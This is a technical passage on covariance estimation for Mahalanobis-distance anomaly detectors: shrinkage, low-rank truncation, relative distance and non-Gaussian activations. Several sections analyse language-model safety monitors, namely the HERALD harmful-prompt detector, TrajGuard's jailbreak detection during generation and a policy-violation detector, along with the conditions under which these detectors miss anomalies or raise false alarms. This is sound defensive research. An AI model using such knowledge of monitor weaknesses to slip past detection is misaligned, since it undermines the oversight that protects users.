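A dominant direction causes the opposite failure, too little shrinkage. Suppose that one of the 4,096 directions holds 99% of the variance and the rest share the remainder equally. With 8,192 examples, the Ledoit–Wolf intensity is about 0.00025, because shrinking the one huge eigenvalue would add a large error to the covariance estimate. Shrinkage this weak adds only 2.5% to the variance of an ordinary direction. The detector keeps about 0.74 of the ideal separation for an evenly spread anomaly, compared with 0.71 for the plain inverse. Without the dominant direction, the same method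 would shrink almost fully and lose almost no separation.

It makes more sense to choose λ by detection error. Dobriban and Wager's formula allows this once r² has been estimated. Elkhalil and colleagues estimate the error directly from the fitting data, for both tied and separate covariances. Simply substituting the sample means and covariance into the error formula gives a misleading answer because the same examples determine the direction and test it. The estimate for the tied detector corrects the class means for their noise and multiplies the standard deviation of the fitting scores by 1/(1 − k/n), where

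k = ∑ⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ)

The quantity k is, in effect, the number of dimensions the detector uses. It equals d when λ is zero and falls as λ grows.

In simulations, this estimate was more accurate than five-fold cross-validation and the bootstrap, two standard methods that refit the detector many times. On images of handwritten digits with 256 pixels, which are far from Gaussian, Elkhalil and colleagues used the estimate only to find a promising range of λ, then tried 50 values in that range. When they increased the examples per class from 100 to 400, the best λ for the tied detector fell from 0.28 to 0.05 for one pair of digits and from 0.21 to 0.08 for another. The detector with separate covariances was more sensitive to the choice of λ. Its error rates ranged from 0.9% to 2.7%, and those of the tied detector from 1.8% to 3.1%. These error rates are somewhat optimistic because Elkhalil and colleagues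 chose the final λ using the test images.

A one-class detector has no harmful examples for estimating its error, so the choice of λ rests on an assumption about where anomalies will lie. A large λ suits anomalies in directions where benign inputs vary a lot, and a small λ suits anomalies in directions where benign inputs vary little.

### The threshold depends on the unknown covariance

With the plain inverse, the correct threshold for Gaussian data depends only on d and n. Adding a ridge term removes this advantage, because Σ no longer cancels and the threshold depends on it too.

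At n = 8,192, d = 4,096 and λ = 0.1, new benign inputs score about 6,080 on average if all the true variances are 1, with a standard deviation of about 170. For the covariance with quiet and loud directions, the average is about 4,070 and the standard deviation about 110. A threshold of 4,340 would flag about 1% of benign inputs in the second case and all of them in the first. The threshold therefore can't be set from n, d and λ alone, because it also depends on the true covariance. The second average is close to 4,096, the mean that the chi-squared law predicts, but this is a coincidence.

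It is still possible to estimate the average for a particular data set. Dobriban and Wager use a limit from Ledoit and Péché that, in terms of k, gives

average score of new benign inputs ≈ k / (1 − k/n)

For the plain detector this is d/(1 − γ), as before. The fitting data score k on average, so shrinkage narrows the gap between fitting data and new inputs without closing it. In the second case above, the fitting data score about 2,720 on average and new inputs about 4,070, so a threshold taken from the fitting scores would still flag nearly every new input.

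### Shrinkage with a few examples per intent

*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, written by Amazon researchers for a 2023 conference and posted in 2026, studies chatbots that must recognize a fixed set of user intents and reject other requests. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model with 768-dimensional activations, on five or ten sentences per intent and scored each new sentence by its distance to the nearest intent.

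One test of why the detector did badly kept the model trained on five sentences per intent and changed only the number of activations used to estimate the covariance. On the ROSTD data set, the AUROC (here on a scale of 0 to 100) was 85.0 with 60 activations and 98.9 with 30,000. A model trained on the full data reached 99.8. The activations therefore contained almost all the necessary information, but the covariance estimate from 60 activations kept the detector from using it. Part of the gain may have another cause, because the larger set consisted mostly of sentences the model had not been trained on, and their activations probably resembled those of new inputs more closely.

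Shrinkage recovered much of the loss without any extra data. The researchers used a fixed intensity of 0.1 throughout:

| Data set | Examples (5 per intent) | Plain | Shrinkage | Examples (10 per intent) | Plain | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 coarse intents | 15 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 30 | 87.2 | 96.5 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 50 | 85.3 | 90.7 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 85.1 | 94.4 | 120 | 94.4 | 97.4 |
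| CLINC150, 150 intents | 750 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 1,500 | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage was always within about 0.1 points of shrinkage with a fixed intensity. The diagonal matrix, which ignores correlations, was always within a point of the fixed intensity too, so the gain on the smallest data sets cannot come from better estimates of correlations. With 15 examples, the pseudo-inverse uses at most 14 of the 768 directions, while every alternative in the study also uses the rest.

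### The missing peak at n = d

On CLINC150 with five sentences per intent, the plain covariance estimate reached an AUROC of 94.3, half a point below shrinkage and far above what the formula for equal variances predicts. This setting has 750 examples in 768 dimensions, almost exactly where the plain detector should perform worst. The formula predicts that the detector keeps 0.15 of the ideal separation with 750 examples and 0.70 with 1,500. If 0.70 corresponds to the AUROC of 96.1 observed with 1,500 examples, then 0.15 should give about 65.

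The study's choice of centre for the covariance does not seem to explain this. Its formula measures deviations from the mean of all examples instead of from each intent's mean, so the matrix includes the differences between intents. Those differences occupy up to 149 strong directions, which leaves 600 independent deviations for the other 619 dimensions, just as close to the peak. If the software did subtract each intent's mean, the matrix would have rank 600, well below the peak, but the same calculation would still predict an AUROC of only about 87.

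A more plausible explanation is that training made most of the small eigenvalues negligible. The researchers trained for 45 passes over five sentences per intent, which may have pushed each intent's activations almost onto a single point. Standard pseudo-inverse software sets eigenvalues below a small cutoff to zero. If that happened here, the detector used only the stronger, better-estimated directions, even though the user had asked for no regularization.

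The mix of test sentences could also hide a large loss of separation. Most out-of-domain sentences may lie so far from every known intent that 0.15 of the separation is enough to detect them, while the rest may resemble known intents too closely to detect even with a perfect covariance estimate. The AUROC would then stay nearly constant even if the separation changed several-fold. The sample eigenvalues would help to distinguish these explanations, but the study does not report them.

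Two other experiments in the study crossed n = d. On ROSTD, performance rose steeply up to about 400 points used to estimate the covariance and modestly after that, and the study doesn't mention a drop near 768. The other experiment varied the number of CLINC150 intents, with ten sentences each, and the plain estimate caught up with shrinkage as the number of intents grew. There, n would have passed d at about 77 intents. Unless the tested sizes skipped the affected range, the formulas for Gaussian data with equal variances exaggerate the peak for these activations.

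### Shrinkage in detectors of harmful prompts

The plain inverse worsened results far more in HERALD, a detector of harmful prompts built from two-class discriminants (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*). At each layer of a language model, HERALD computes the direction Σ̂⁻¹(μ̂_h − μ̂_b) from labelled prompts and projects the last-token activation onto it. A small neural network then classifies the prompt from seven numbers that describe how the projection changes across layers.

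Mohammad and Bayazıt tried four ways of inverting the covariance. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 dimensions, they report these F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts flagged:

| Covariance | F1, full training set | F1, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inverse | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Diagonal | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 86.0 | 81.7 |
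| Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 79.6 |

With 100 samples, fixed ridge scores 2.1 points higher than Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage in the reported results, although the accompanying text says that Ledoit–Wolf has a particular advantage at that sample size and that ridge underperforms. The result is unsurprising because Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage does not minimize detection error.

The raw inverse did worse than choosing directions at random, which gave 77.2 with the full training set. Overfitting could explain this, because the raw inverse separates the fitting prompts unrealistically well and the small network then learns from projections that new prompts do not reproduce. Random directions do not cause that mismatch. Using the difference between the class means without any covariance gave 85.8, only half a point below Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. Most of shrinkage's apparent benefit in this detector therefore comes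 from avoiding the harm done by the raw inverse, and the correlations add little.

Mohammad and Bayazıt also tested the stability of the directions by fitting them on five random selections of 80% of the training data. The average cosine similarities were between 0.972 and 0.994, where 1 means identical directions. They describe the selections as independent, but any two share about 80% of their examples. If the sampling noise in the directions behaves like the noise in an average, non-overlapping samples of the same size would give similarities of roughly 0.86 to 0.97. High similarity also doesn't show that the directions are correct, because strong shrinkage makes a direction stable even where it removes useful information.

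Chen and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with two methods that need no covariance matrix, fitting every detector only to safe prompts. Both methods use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a much longer vector with few nonzero entries. They group the safe prompts into clusters and score a new prompt on a limited set of features, either by its distance from the nearest cluster or by how badly the autoencoder reconstructs it. The better of the two beat the Mahalanobis detector on all six language models, but by only 0.003 in AUROC on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 26B. The gap was between 0.02 and 0.04 on three others and 0.08 on GPT-oss 20B (0.919 against 0.843). On every model, the Mahalanobis detector trailed the supervised linear classifier by more than it trailed these methods, so the lack of harmful examples lowered AUROC more than the choice of unsupervised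 method did.

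## Keeping only some directions: low-rank detectors

A low-rank detector keeps only k of the d directions, usually the principal directions with the largest sample eigenvalues, and fits the Gaussian in the subspace they span. Shrinkage, by contrast, reweights the directions but keeps all d in the score. With 50 directions instead of 4,096, the covariance has 1,275 distinct entries instead of 8.4 million, and a thousand prompts are enough to estimate it well. But deviations outside those 50 directions don't affect the score.

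### The procedure

The fit starts from the sample covariance and its k leading principal directions. The score consists of the first k terms of the usual sum:

s_k(x) = ∑ⱼ (uⱼᵀ(x − μ̂))² / λⱼ, summed over j = 1, …, k

A designer can add a second score for the part of the deviation that these directions miss:

r(x) = ‖x − μ̂‖² − ∑ⱼ (uⱼᵀ(x − μ̂))², with the same sum over j

Dividing r(x) by the average of the d − k smallest eigenvalues and adding the result to s_k(x) gives the Mahalanobis score for a covariance in which that average replaces each of those eigenvalues. This is a form of shrinkage, and the combined score can still detect anomalies outside the k directions.

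If the k directions were fixed in advance, all the finite-sample formulas for Gaussian data would hold with k in place of d. For k = 50 and n = 1,000, the ratio of dimensions to examples falls from 4.1 to 0.05. New benign inputs score 52.7 on average instead of the ideal 50, and a chi-squared threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate flags about 2.5% of them. The detector keeps √0.95, or 97%, of the separation available within the 50 directions.

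Dropping directions also removes noise that would remain even if the covariance were known exactly. Each direction adds 2 to the variance of the benign scores, so their standard deviation is 10 with 50 directions and 90.5 with 4,096. With the true covariance, k directions separate anomalies better than all d when they contain more than a fraction √(k/d) of the anomaly's squared Mahalanobis distance. For 50 of 4,096 directions, that fraction is 11%.

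For the earlier anomaly with Δ² = 300, the detection rate depends heavily on the share of the squared distance that lies in the kept directions. At a 1% false alarm rate, a detector with the true covariance in all 4,096 directions finds 81% of such anomalies. A detector with 50 known directions finds about 98% if those directions contain a fifth of the squared distance. If the anomaly deviates equally in every direction after whitening, the 50 directions contain only 1.2% of the squared distance, and the detector finds about 3%.

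### Directions taken from the same data

In practice the directions come from the same examples as the variances, so k/n understates the estimation error. New inputs vary less along the top sample directions than the fitting data do.

Suppose a detector is fitted to 1,000 activations whose true variance is 1 in all 4,096 directions. The 50 largest sample eigenvalues then average about 8.4, while new inputs have a variance of 1 along those directions. If the detector keeps only those 50 directions, the average score is therefore 50 for the fitting data and about 6 for new benign inputs. A chi-squared threshold of 76 would flag almost no benign inputs, but it would also miss most anomalies. The plain detector instead gives new inputs scores that are too high.

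Real activations have some strong directions, and these are easier to estimate. The spike formulas give the following limits for a single strong direction at the same sample size, where the detection threshold for spikes is 3.02:

| True variance | Sample eigenvalue | Angle between true and estimated direction | Variance of new inputs along the estimated direction | Average contribution to the score (ideally 1) |
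|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 9.2 | 69° | 1.3 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 14.6 | 36° | 6.9 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 104 | 12° | 96 | 0.92 |

A held-out threshold can correct the overall scale, which is most of the problem for strong directions. Suppose an anomaly is shifted along the true direction in the row for variance 10. The ratio of its squared shift to the benign variance is only about 5% smaller along the estimated direction than along the true one. In the row for 3.5, the ratio is about two thirds smaller, and no threshold can make up for that loss.

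The residual score r(x) errs in the other direction, averaging about 3,670 on the fitting data and 4,050 on new benign inputs when the true variances are equal. The new inputs' scores have a standard deviation of 90, so a threshold taken from the fitting residuals would flag nearly all of them, as with the plain detector.

Splitting the data solves the calibration problem for s_k(x). If 500 prompts determine the directions and the other 500 determine the mean and covariance along them, the F distribution is again exact for Gaussian data, with k = 50 and n = 500. However, the directions are less accurate because fewer examples determine them.

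### Choosing k

The most common rule keeps enough directions to explain a chosen share of the total variance. *ReMaD* uses 99%, or 95% if the smallest eigenvalue kept at 95% is at least 1% of the largest. The rule needs no anomalous examples, but explained variance does not distinguish structure from noise. With 1,000 examples of the equal-variance data above, a 95% rule would keep about 860 directions, even though no direction truly varies more than another. If one direction held 99% of the variance, the 99% rule could keep only that direction.

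A stricter rule keeps only sample eigenvalues above the Marchenko–Pastur edge, which are too large to come from noise. With noise of variance σ², the edge is σ²(1 + √γ)², or 9.1σ² for 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions. The rule would keep essentially nothing on the equal-variance data. It needs an estimate of σ² and assumes that the noise has the same variance in every direction. If the eigenvalues decline gradually instead of levelling off, there is no single noise level to use.

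With labelled anomalies, one can try different values of k and keep the best. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) tried this on a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the anomalies. The AUROC rose to 0.797 at k = 76 and fell to 0.75 with all directions. But the best k for one kind of anomaly may be a poor choice for another. Benign validation data can be used to measure how well each k describes normal inputs, but not how well it detects anomalies.

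### The best weights when noise hides the signal

Gavish and colleagues define a distance that counts only the signal, and derive both a cutoff and a set of weights. They assume that Gaussian noise adds the same variance in every direction. Directions without signal get no weight. If the noise variance is 1, a direction with signal and total variance ℓ has signal variance ℓ − 1, so its correct weight is 1/(ℓ − 1).

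Their estimators keep the sample directions and choose a weight for each sample eigenvalue, with zero weight for eigenvalues inside the Marchenko–Pastur range. They measure error by the worst case, the largest error in the squared distance over all deviations of length 1. For large n and d, the best rule first undoes the bias in the eigenvalue:

ℓ̂(λ) = ½ [λ + 1 − γ + √((λ + 1 − γ)² − 4λ)]

It then gives the direction a weight of 1/(ℓ̂(λ) − 1) if λ is above (1 + √γ)², and zero otherwise.

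The earlier spike of 3 at γ = 0.5 has a sample eigenvalue of 3.75. The formula recovers ℓ̂ = 3 and gives the correct weight of 0.5, whereas subtracting the noise variance without correcting the bias gives 1/2.75 = 0.36. The correction reduces the worst-case error only from 0.31 to 0.27, because the estimated direction is still 33° away from the true one. With the correct weight, the error is the weight times the sine of this angle, or 0.5 × 0.55.

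This result requires a small, fixed number of signal directions with distinct variances, and a ratio d/n of at most 1. A thousand prompts in 4,096 dimensions give a ratio of about 4.1, so the result doesn't cover that case. It also assumes that the mean and noise level are known, though Gavish and colleagues note that both assumptions can be removed.

The more important limitation for anomaly detection is that the rule is optimal for recovering the signal distance from noisy measurements, but not necessarily for finding unusual inputs. An input that deviates far from the benign mean, but only in directions without signal, has a signal distance of zero. The weights also don't account for the noise in benign inputs. Along a perfectly known signal direction, a benign input contributes ℓ/(ℓ − 1) on average, or 2 when the signal and noise variances are equal, so a chi-squared threshold with k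 degrees of freedom would be too low.

### Where the anomalies lie

Truncation helps when the discarded directions contribute mostly noise, and hurts when they contain the anomalies. It is usually justified by the fact that the smallest sample eigenvalues are the worst estimated and have the most influence, but this applies only to directions estimated from the sample. For Gaussian data, the plain inverse of the sample covariance inflates the score of every fixed deviation by the same factor on average, so a direction with little benign variance is no harder to use than any other.

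Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found a case where truncation would discard the most useful directions. They tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, with 512 activations in its final layer, on pictures of house numbers. The nine directions with the highest variance within classes explained about 70% of the variance but gave an AUROC of 0.881. The other 503 directions gave 0.941, slightly more than the 0.939 from all 512.

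The directions useful for detection were nearly useless for classification. Kamoi and Kobayashi ran a separate analysis without subtracting the class means. A classifier using only the top nine directions was 94.1% accurate, the same as one using all directions. A classifier using only the remaining directions was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. A single Gaussian fitted without class labels still detected house numbers as well as the class-conditional version, with an AUROC of 0.939.

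Ren and colleagues found the reverse for anomalies that resemble the training images. In their CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 photographs scored higher than normal images along the top 120 directions and about the same along the rest. Removing the top directions lowered the AUROC. The single Gaussian that had worked well on house numbers was almost at chance here, with an AUROC of 0.529.

The kind of anomaly could explain the difference. House numbers may activate features that ordinary photographs barely activate, whereas a new kind of animal or vehicle may combine familiar features in an unusual way. However, the two studies also used different networks and training classes. Estimation error is a less likely explanation, since both training sets have 50,000 images and γ was about 0.01. These experiments therefore show where the anomalies lay, but not how well a detector could use the low-variance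 directions with only a few thousand examples.

The useful directions vary between models, even for the same anomalies. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) fitted detectors to ImageNet photographs using many pretrained image models. They recomputed the share of anomalies missed at a 5% false alarm rate using only the K highest-variance or K lowest-variance directions. Some models came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. A vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection did best mainly with low-variance directions.

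A large average difference between normal and anomalous inputs did not guarantee good detection either. One model had a larger difference than a related model along many directions, but detected anomalies no better. When individual scores vary widely, the scores for normal and anomalous inputs can overlap heavily even if their averages are far apart.

Janiak and colleagues also tried to predict detection performance from normal images alone. They multiplied the number of directions in which activations vary locally, estimated from each image's 50 nearest neighbours, by how steeply the within-class eigenvalues decline. Lower values went with better detection for all three versions of the Mahalanobis distance they tested. This measure can help in choosing a model, but it doesn't determine which directions to keep.

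Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, argues that the Mahalanobis distance puts too much weight on low-variance directions. Balachandran ran a model on each input once normally and 25 times with some of its attention heads switched off, then summarised the responses in 77 numbers and used these instead of raw activations. In four settings, the tenth of directions with the highest variance held 86% to 94% of the squared shift between normal and anomalous inputs. The tenth with the lowest variance held at most 0.5% of the shift but contributed 9% to 27% of the squared Mahalanobis distance, which Balachandran interprets as weight wasted on noise.

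A small shift can be strong evidence in directions where normal inputs hardly vary, so those shares do not establish waste. The lowest-variance tenth of directions accounts for only a tenth of the variance of benign scores. With an accurate Gaussian fit, dropping it would therefore improve separation only if it contributed less than about 5% of the squared distance, and it contributed more in all four settings.

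Balachandran's shrinkage experiment is better evidence because it measures detection directly. Replacing the unshrunk covariance with a multiple of the identity raised AUROC in four of six settings, by up to 0.08. AUROC fell in the other two, from 0.891 to 0.881 and from 0.838 to 0.808. High-variance directions were therefore more useful in most of these settings.

Labels would remove much of the uncertainty about which directions matter. Across 19 settings, a supervised linear classifier on the same 77 numbers had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. In the hardest setting it reached 0.88, while the best unsupervised detector reached 0.60. The 19 settings exclude a faulty test in which the supposed anomalies, a class of office memos, were also in the fitting data. The AUROC on that test rose from 0.326 to 0.911 after Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the model.

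### Subtracting the directions that classes share

With several classes of normal input, one can drop directions without choosing k. Ren and colleagues propose the relative Mahalanobis distance, which compares the distance from each class with the distance from a single Gaussian fitted to all the data:

s_rel(x) = min_c (x − μ̂_c)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x − μ̂_c) − (x − μ̂₀)ᵀ Σ̂₀⁻¹ (x − μ̂₀)

Here Σ̂ is the tied covariance, and μ̂₀ and Σ̂₀ are estimated without the class labels. Apart from constants, the score is a log-likelihood ratio. It is high when the single broad Gaussian fits the input better than any class's Gaussian does.

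The covariance of all the data is the tied covariance plus the covariance of the class means, Σ̂₀ = Σ̂ + B̂. After whitening with Σ̂, a direction in which all the class means coincide adds the same amount to both distances, so the subtraction removes it. In a direction where the means have variance b, the squared deviation keeps a weight of b/(1 + b). The score therefore favours directions that distinguish the classes, which need not be those with the highest variance.

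The cancellation is also exact for the estimated matrices, because they satisfy the same identity. With C classes, the means span at most C − 1 directions after whitening, so the relative distance uses at most 9 directions for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100. Noise from the other directions cancels, but in the directions that remain, the score still depends on Σ̂⁻¹ and its estimation error.

Ren and colleagues simulated two normal classes in 1,024 dimensions that differed only in the first coordinate, with 10,000 training points each, and anomalies that lay farther out along the same coordinate. The ordinary distance had an AUROC of 0.83, while the relative distance separated the anomalies from the normal points perfectly. The formula for a known covariance also predicts about 0.83 for the ordinary distance, so almost all of its shortfall came from the 1,023 irrelevant coordinates rather than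 from estimation error.

On real data the gain depended on how the model had been trained:

| Normal and anomalous inputs | Model | Ordinary distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, pretrained only | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 |
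| Known and unknown user intents | BERT language model, pretrained only | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| Known and unknown user intents | BERT language model, fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 |

Fine-tuning on the normal classes seems to suppress the shared variation, so there is little left to subtract. Janiak and colleagues likewise found the largest gains on ImageNet for models without fine-tuning. ImageNet's 1,000 classes can outnumber the activation dimensions, so the relative distance may reweight every direction without removing any.

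By the same algebra, moving an input any distance along a direction that the classes share does not change its relative score. If house numbers stand out mainly in such directions, as the results of Kamoi and Kobayashi suggest, subtraction could remove most of the evidence for detecting them. With only one class of benign inputs, the two distances are identical, so the relative score is always zero. Anyone fitting a safety detector to a single pool of benign prompts would need to divide the prompts into classes or find a different reference distribution.

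### Low-rank detectors in use

*ReMaD* applies truncation to image models of the CLIP family, which learn from pictures paired with text. It tests three of these models, with 512 to 768 activations, on four sets of normal images. Each set has one group of similar anomalies and one of very different ones, which gives 24 comparisons. Truncation had the best AUROC in 22 of them, tied in one and lost in one. The gains were 0.017 to 0.078 on ImageNet and at most about 0.01 on the other three sets.

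Truncation probably helped on ImageNet because the discarded directions contained little information about those anomalies. Lower estimation error cannot explain the gains, since the full covariance is already accurate with about 1.28 million training images (γ below 0.001).

Papernotes' *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, a summary of a 2026 conference paper, describes a detector for breaches of company policy that works with far fewer examples. It whitens the activations of compliant conversations and scores new activations by their length after whitening. A small set of compliant and violating examples determines the layer and the threshold. On DynaBench, a collection of conversations to check against business policies, the detector reached an F1 score of 86.0 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 73.1 for DynaGuard-8B, a model trained for the task.

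In a separate comparison of anomaly detectors, whitening scored 82.2 with Qwen2.5-7B and 74.3 with Llama-3.1-8B, while the full-covariance Mahalanobis distance scored 67.2 and 65.8. Whitening in all directions would give exactly the Mahalanobis distance, so the gap must come from keeping fewer directions or from another difference in setup. The summary attributes the weaker result to using the full covariance matrix in high dimensions. A nearest-neighbour method that uses no covariance scored 78.5 with Qwen2.5-7B, so most of the 15-point improvement with that model was possible without a better covariance estimate.

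The exact number of directions, k, mattered little, as F1 stayed between 72.4 and 76.7 for k from 10 to 50. F1 was 75.6 with 100 examples per policy category and 79.1 with 750. This is consistent with a low-rank fit needing few examples, but Papernotes gives no false alarm rate. The threshold maximises the detection rate minus the false alarm rate on the calibration examples, which does not fix the false alarm rate at a chosen level.

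*TrajGuard* uses truncation to detect jailbreaks while a model writes its answer. At each of eight layers, it averages the activations of the last three tokens and projects the average onto 64 principal directions. It fits one Gaussian to 8,000 benign instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones, then scores an activation by its distance from the benign mean minus its distance from the malicious mean. If each instruction contributes one activation, the projection reduces the ratio of dimensions to examples for the benign fit from about 0.5 to 0.008.

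The detector smooths these scores over tokens and averages them over layers. If the result stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, generation pauses and the language model itself classifies the partial answer as safe or unsafe. Across 12 kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from 52% to 2% on Llama-2-7B and from 75% to 10% on Mistral-7B. These were the best and worst results among the four main models.

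These figures describe the Gaussian detector and the judge together. The detector's threshold is the 99.5th percentile of scores on benign validation data, chosen to keep false alarms at or below 0.5%. But on the benign test prompts for Vicuna-7B, false alarms rose by 18.4 percentage points without the judge and by 1.0 with it. The detector called the judge an average of 0.06 times per ordinary instruction and 0.47 times per question in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

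With 64 dimensions and thousands of examples, covariance error is unlikely to be the main cause of these extra alarms. The XSTest questions probably differ from the benign validation data, and using fewer directions does not correct that mismatch. If the percentile applies to single steps, an answer of up to 128 tokens also has many chances to cross the threshold.

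## When activations are not Gaussian or not independent

The formulas for false alarms and detection power assume that the fitting examples are independent and that each benign activation equals a mean plus Σ^½z, where the coordinates of z are independent standard Gaussian variables. Real activations can violate these assumptions in four ways, and collecting more data does not fix all of them.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails | Does more data help? |
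|---|---|---|
| Whitened deviations from the mean all have nearly the same length | Benign scores spread far more widely than the chi-squared law allows | No |
| Each class forms one cluster | The fitted Gaussian covers empty space | Only if the detector also fits more clusters |
| All classes share one covariance (tied detectors) | False alarms pile up in some classes | Only if it makes separate covariances affordable |
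| Examples are independent | Estimation error is larger than n suggests | Yes, if the data come from new prompts |

### Activations of varying length

Suppose that each activation has its own random scale τ, with an average of 1:

x = μ + √τ Σ^½ z

An elliptical distribution has the same elliptical contours as a Gaussian but can have heavier tails. *Tracy-Widom limit for the largest eigenvalue of high-dimensional covariance matrices* (2019) notes that most random matrix results on covariance estimation exclude nearly all such distributions.

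The covariance of x is still Σ, but a detector that knows Σ now gives scores of τ · χ²(d). If v is the variance of τ, the standard deviation of the score divided by its average is

√(2/d + v(1 + 2/d))

For a Gaussian, v is zero and the relative spread shrinks as d grows. Otherwise it levels off at √v. If lengths vary by about 10%, τ varies by about 20% and v is 0.04:

| Dimensions d | Relative spread, Gaussian | Relative spread, lengths varying by 10% |
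|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 50% |
| 100 | 14% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 21% |
| 4,096 | 2.2% | 20% |

At d = 4096 with τ roughly Gaussian, a chi-squared threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 40% of benign inputs. Even lengths that vary by 1% would raise the false alarm rate from 1% to about 4%.

Setting the threshold on held-out benign inputs does not require the Gaussian assumption and would bring the false-alarm rate back to 1%. But the detector would then find only 2.5% of the earlier anomalies with Δ² = 300, compared with 81% for Gaussian data. Its AUROC would be about 0.60 instead of 0.99. These figures assume a perfectly known covariance, so more data cannot improve them.

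Varying lengths also make the covariance harder to estimate. For large n and d, the factor g by which the plain inverse inflates squared distances solves

1 = average over the fitting examples of τᵢg / (1 + γτᵢg)

If every τᵢ is 1, this gives the familiar g = 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.5. If instead half the examples have τ = 0.5 and half have τ = 1.5, g rises to 2.31 at the same γ. *The Random Matrix Regime of Maronna's M-estimator with elliptically distributed samples* (Couillet, Pascal and Silverstein, 2013) derives an equation of the same form for a family of robust estimators. This part of the problem disappears with more data, since g goes to 1 as γ goes to zero.

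### Lengths in real image models

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared the lengths of real activation vectors with the lengths predicted by fitted Gaussians. Their main example was SwinV2-B, an image model with 1,024 activations in the layer before its output. When they sampled vectors from the Gaussian fitted to each ImageNet class, the lengths hardly varied within a class. The real lengths varied widely, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails. Estimation error cannot explain the mismatch, because the fit used more than a million images.

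The classes did not share a covariance either. Müller and Hein measured the squared relative difference between each class's variance and the tied variance, averaged over random directions. For SwinV2-B it was 0.26, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 50%. With roughly 1,280 images per class, sampling error alone would produce a difference of about 4%.

One exception was a vision transformer trained with "augreg", a mix of data augmentation and regularization. The lengths roughly matched what a Gaussian predicts, and the typical difference in class variance was about 22%.

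In SwinV2-B, short activations received low scores whether or not the image was ordinary, so the detector missed many anomalies because their activations were short. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the anomalous activations and got worse when they shortened them. This also explains why Mahalanobis detectors can miss plain black or single-colour images, which activate the network only weakly and so tend to produce short activations.

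### Large coordinates and several clusters

In language models, a few coordinates are often far larger than the rest. The plain detector rescales coordinates, so one that is large in every input does no harm, but one that is large only occasionally does. Suppose a coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 in 99% of benign inputs, and mean 100 and variance 1 in the other 1%. Its overall mean is 1 and its variance is 100.

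An input from the common group with a value of 5 is five standard deviations from that group's mean, but this coordinate adds only 0.16 to its score. A value of 50, which benign inputs never take, adds 24, while a value of 100, which one benign input in a hundred has, adds 98. The Gaussian therefore gives a real group of benign inputs a higher anomaly score than values between the two groups, where no benign inputs fall.

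The failure is even clearer when a class has two clusters of equal size. If they are centred at −5 and 5 along one direction, each with variance 1, the fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 26. The point halfway between the clusters then has a squared distance of 0, the lowest possible, while the cluster centres have 0.96. Measured from the nearer cluster with that cluster's variance, the midpoint's squared distance would be 25. More examples don't fix this, because the estimates converge to the same mean of 0 and variance of 26.

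A designer can fit a separate mean to each cluster, which leaves fewer examples for each mean, or drop the Gaussian. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021), in *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, replaced the Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor, computed from each input's 20 nearest neighbours. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 photographs as anomalies. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detection rate rose from 54% to 64%, and to 66% with a separate model for each class and a distance that ignores vector length.

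The gain mostly vanished on ImageNet. With new ImageNet categories as anomalies, the basic version detected 74.5% on one network and 91.1% on another, compared with 71.6% and 91.8% for the Mahalanobis detector. The version with separate classes did worse than both, at 66% and 78%.

### Tokens and templates are not separate samples

A designer with only 200 prompts can get more activations by using every token. With 50 tokens per prompt, this gives N = 10,000 activations and, at d = 4096, a nominal γ of 0.41. But tokens from one prompt share its topic, language and style, so each new token adds less information than a new prompt would.

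The effective sample size is the number of independent examples that would estimate a quantity equally well. Suppose that any two tokens from the same prompt have correlation ρ in every whitened direction, and that each prompt has m tokens. For the variance along a direction chosen in advance, the effective sample size for Gaussian data is

n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²)

The correlation is squared because a variance is an average of squares, and the squares of two Gaussian values with correlation ρ have correlation ρ². For the mean, the formula uses ρ instead of ρ². With ρ = 0.5, the 10,000 tokens are equivalent to 755 independent examples for estimating a variance and 392 for estimating the mean. With 755 as the sample size, γ is 5.4 instead of 0.41.

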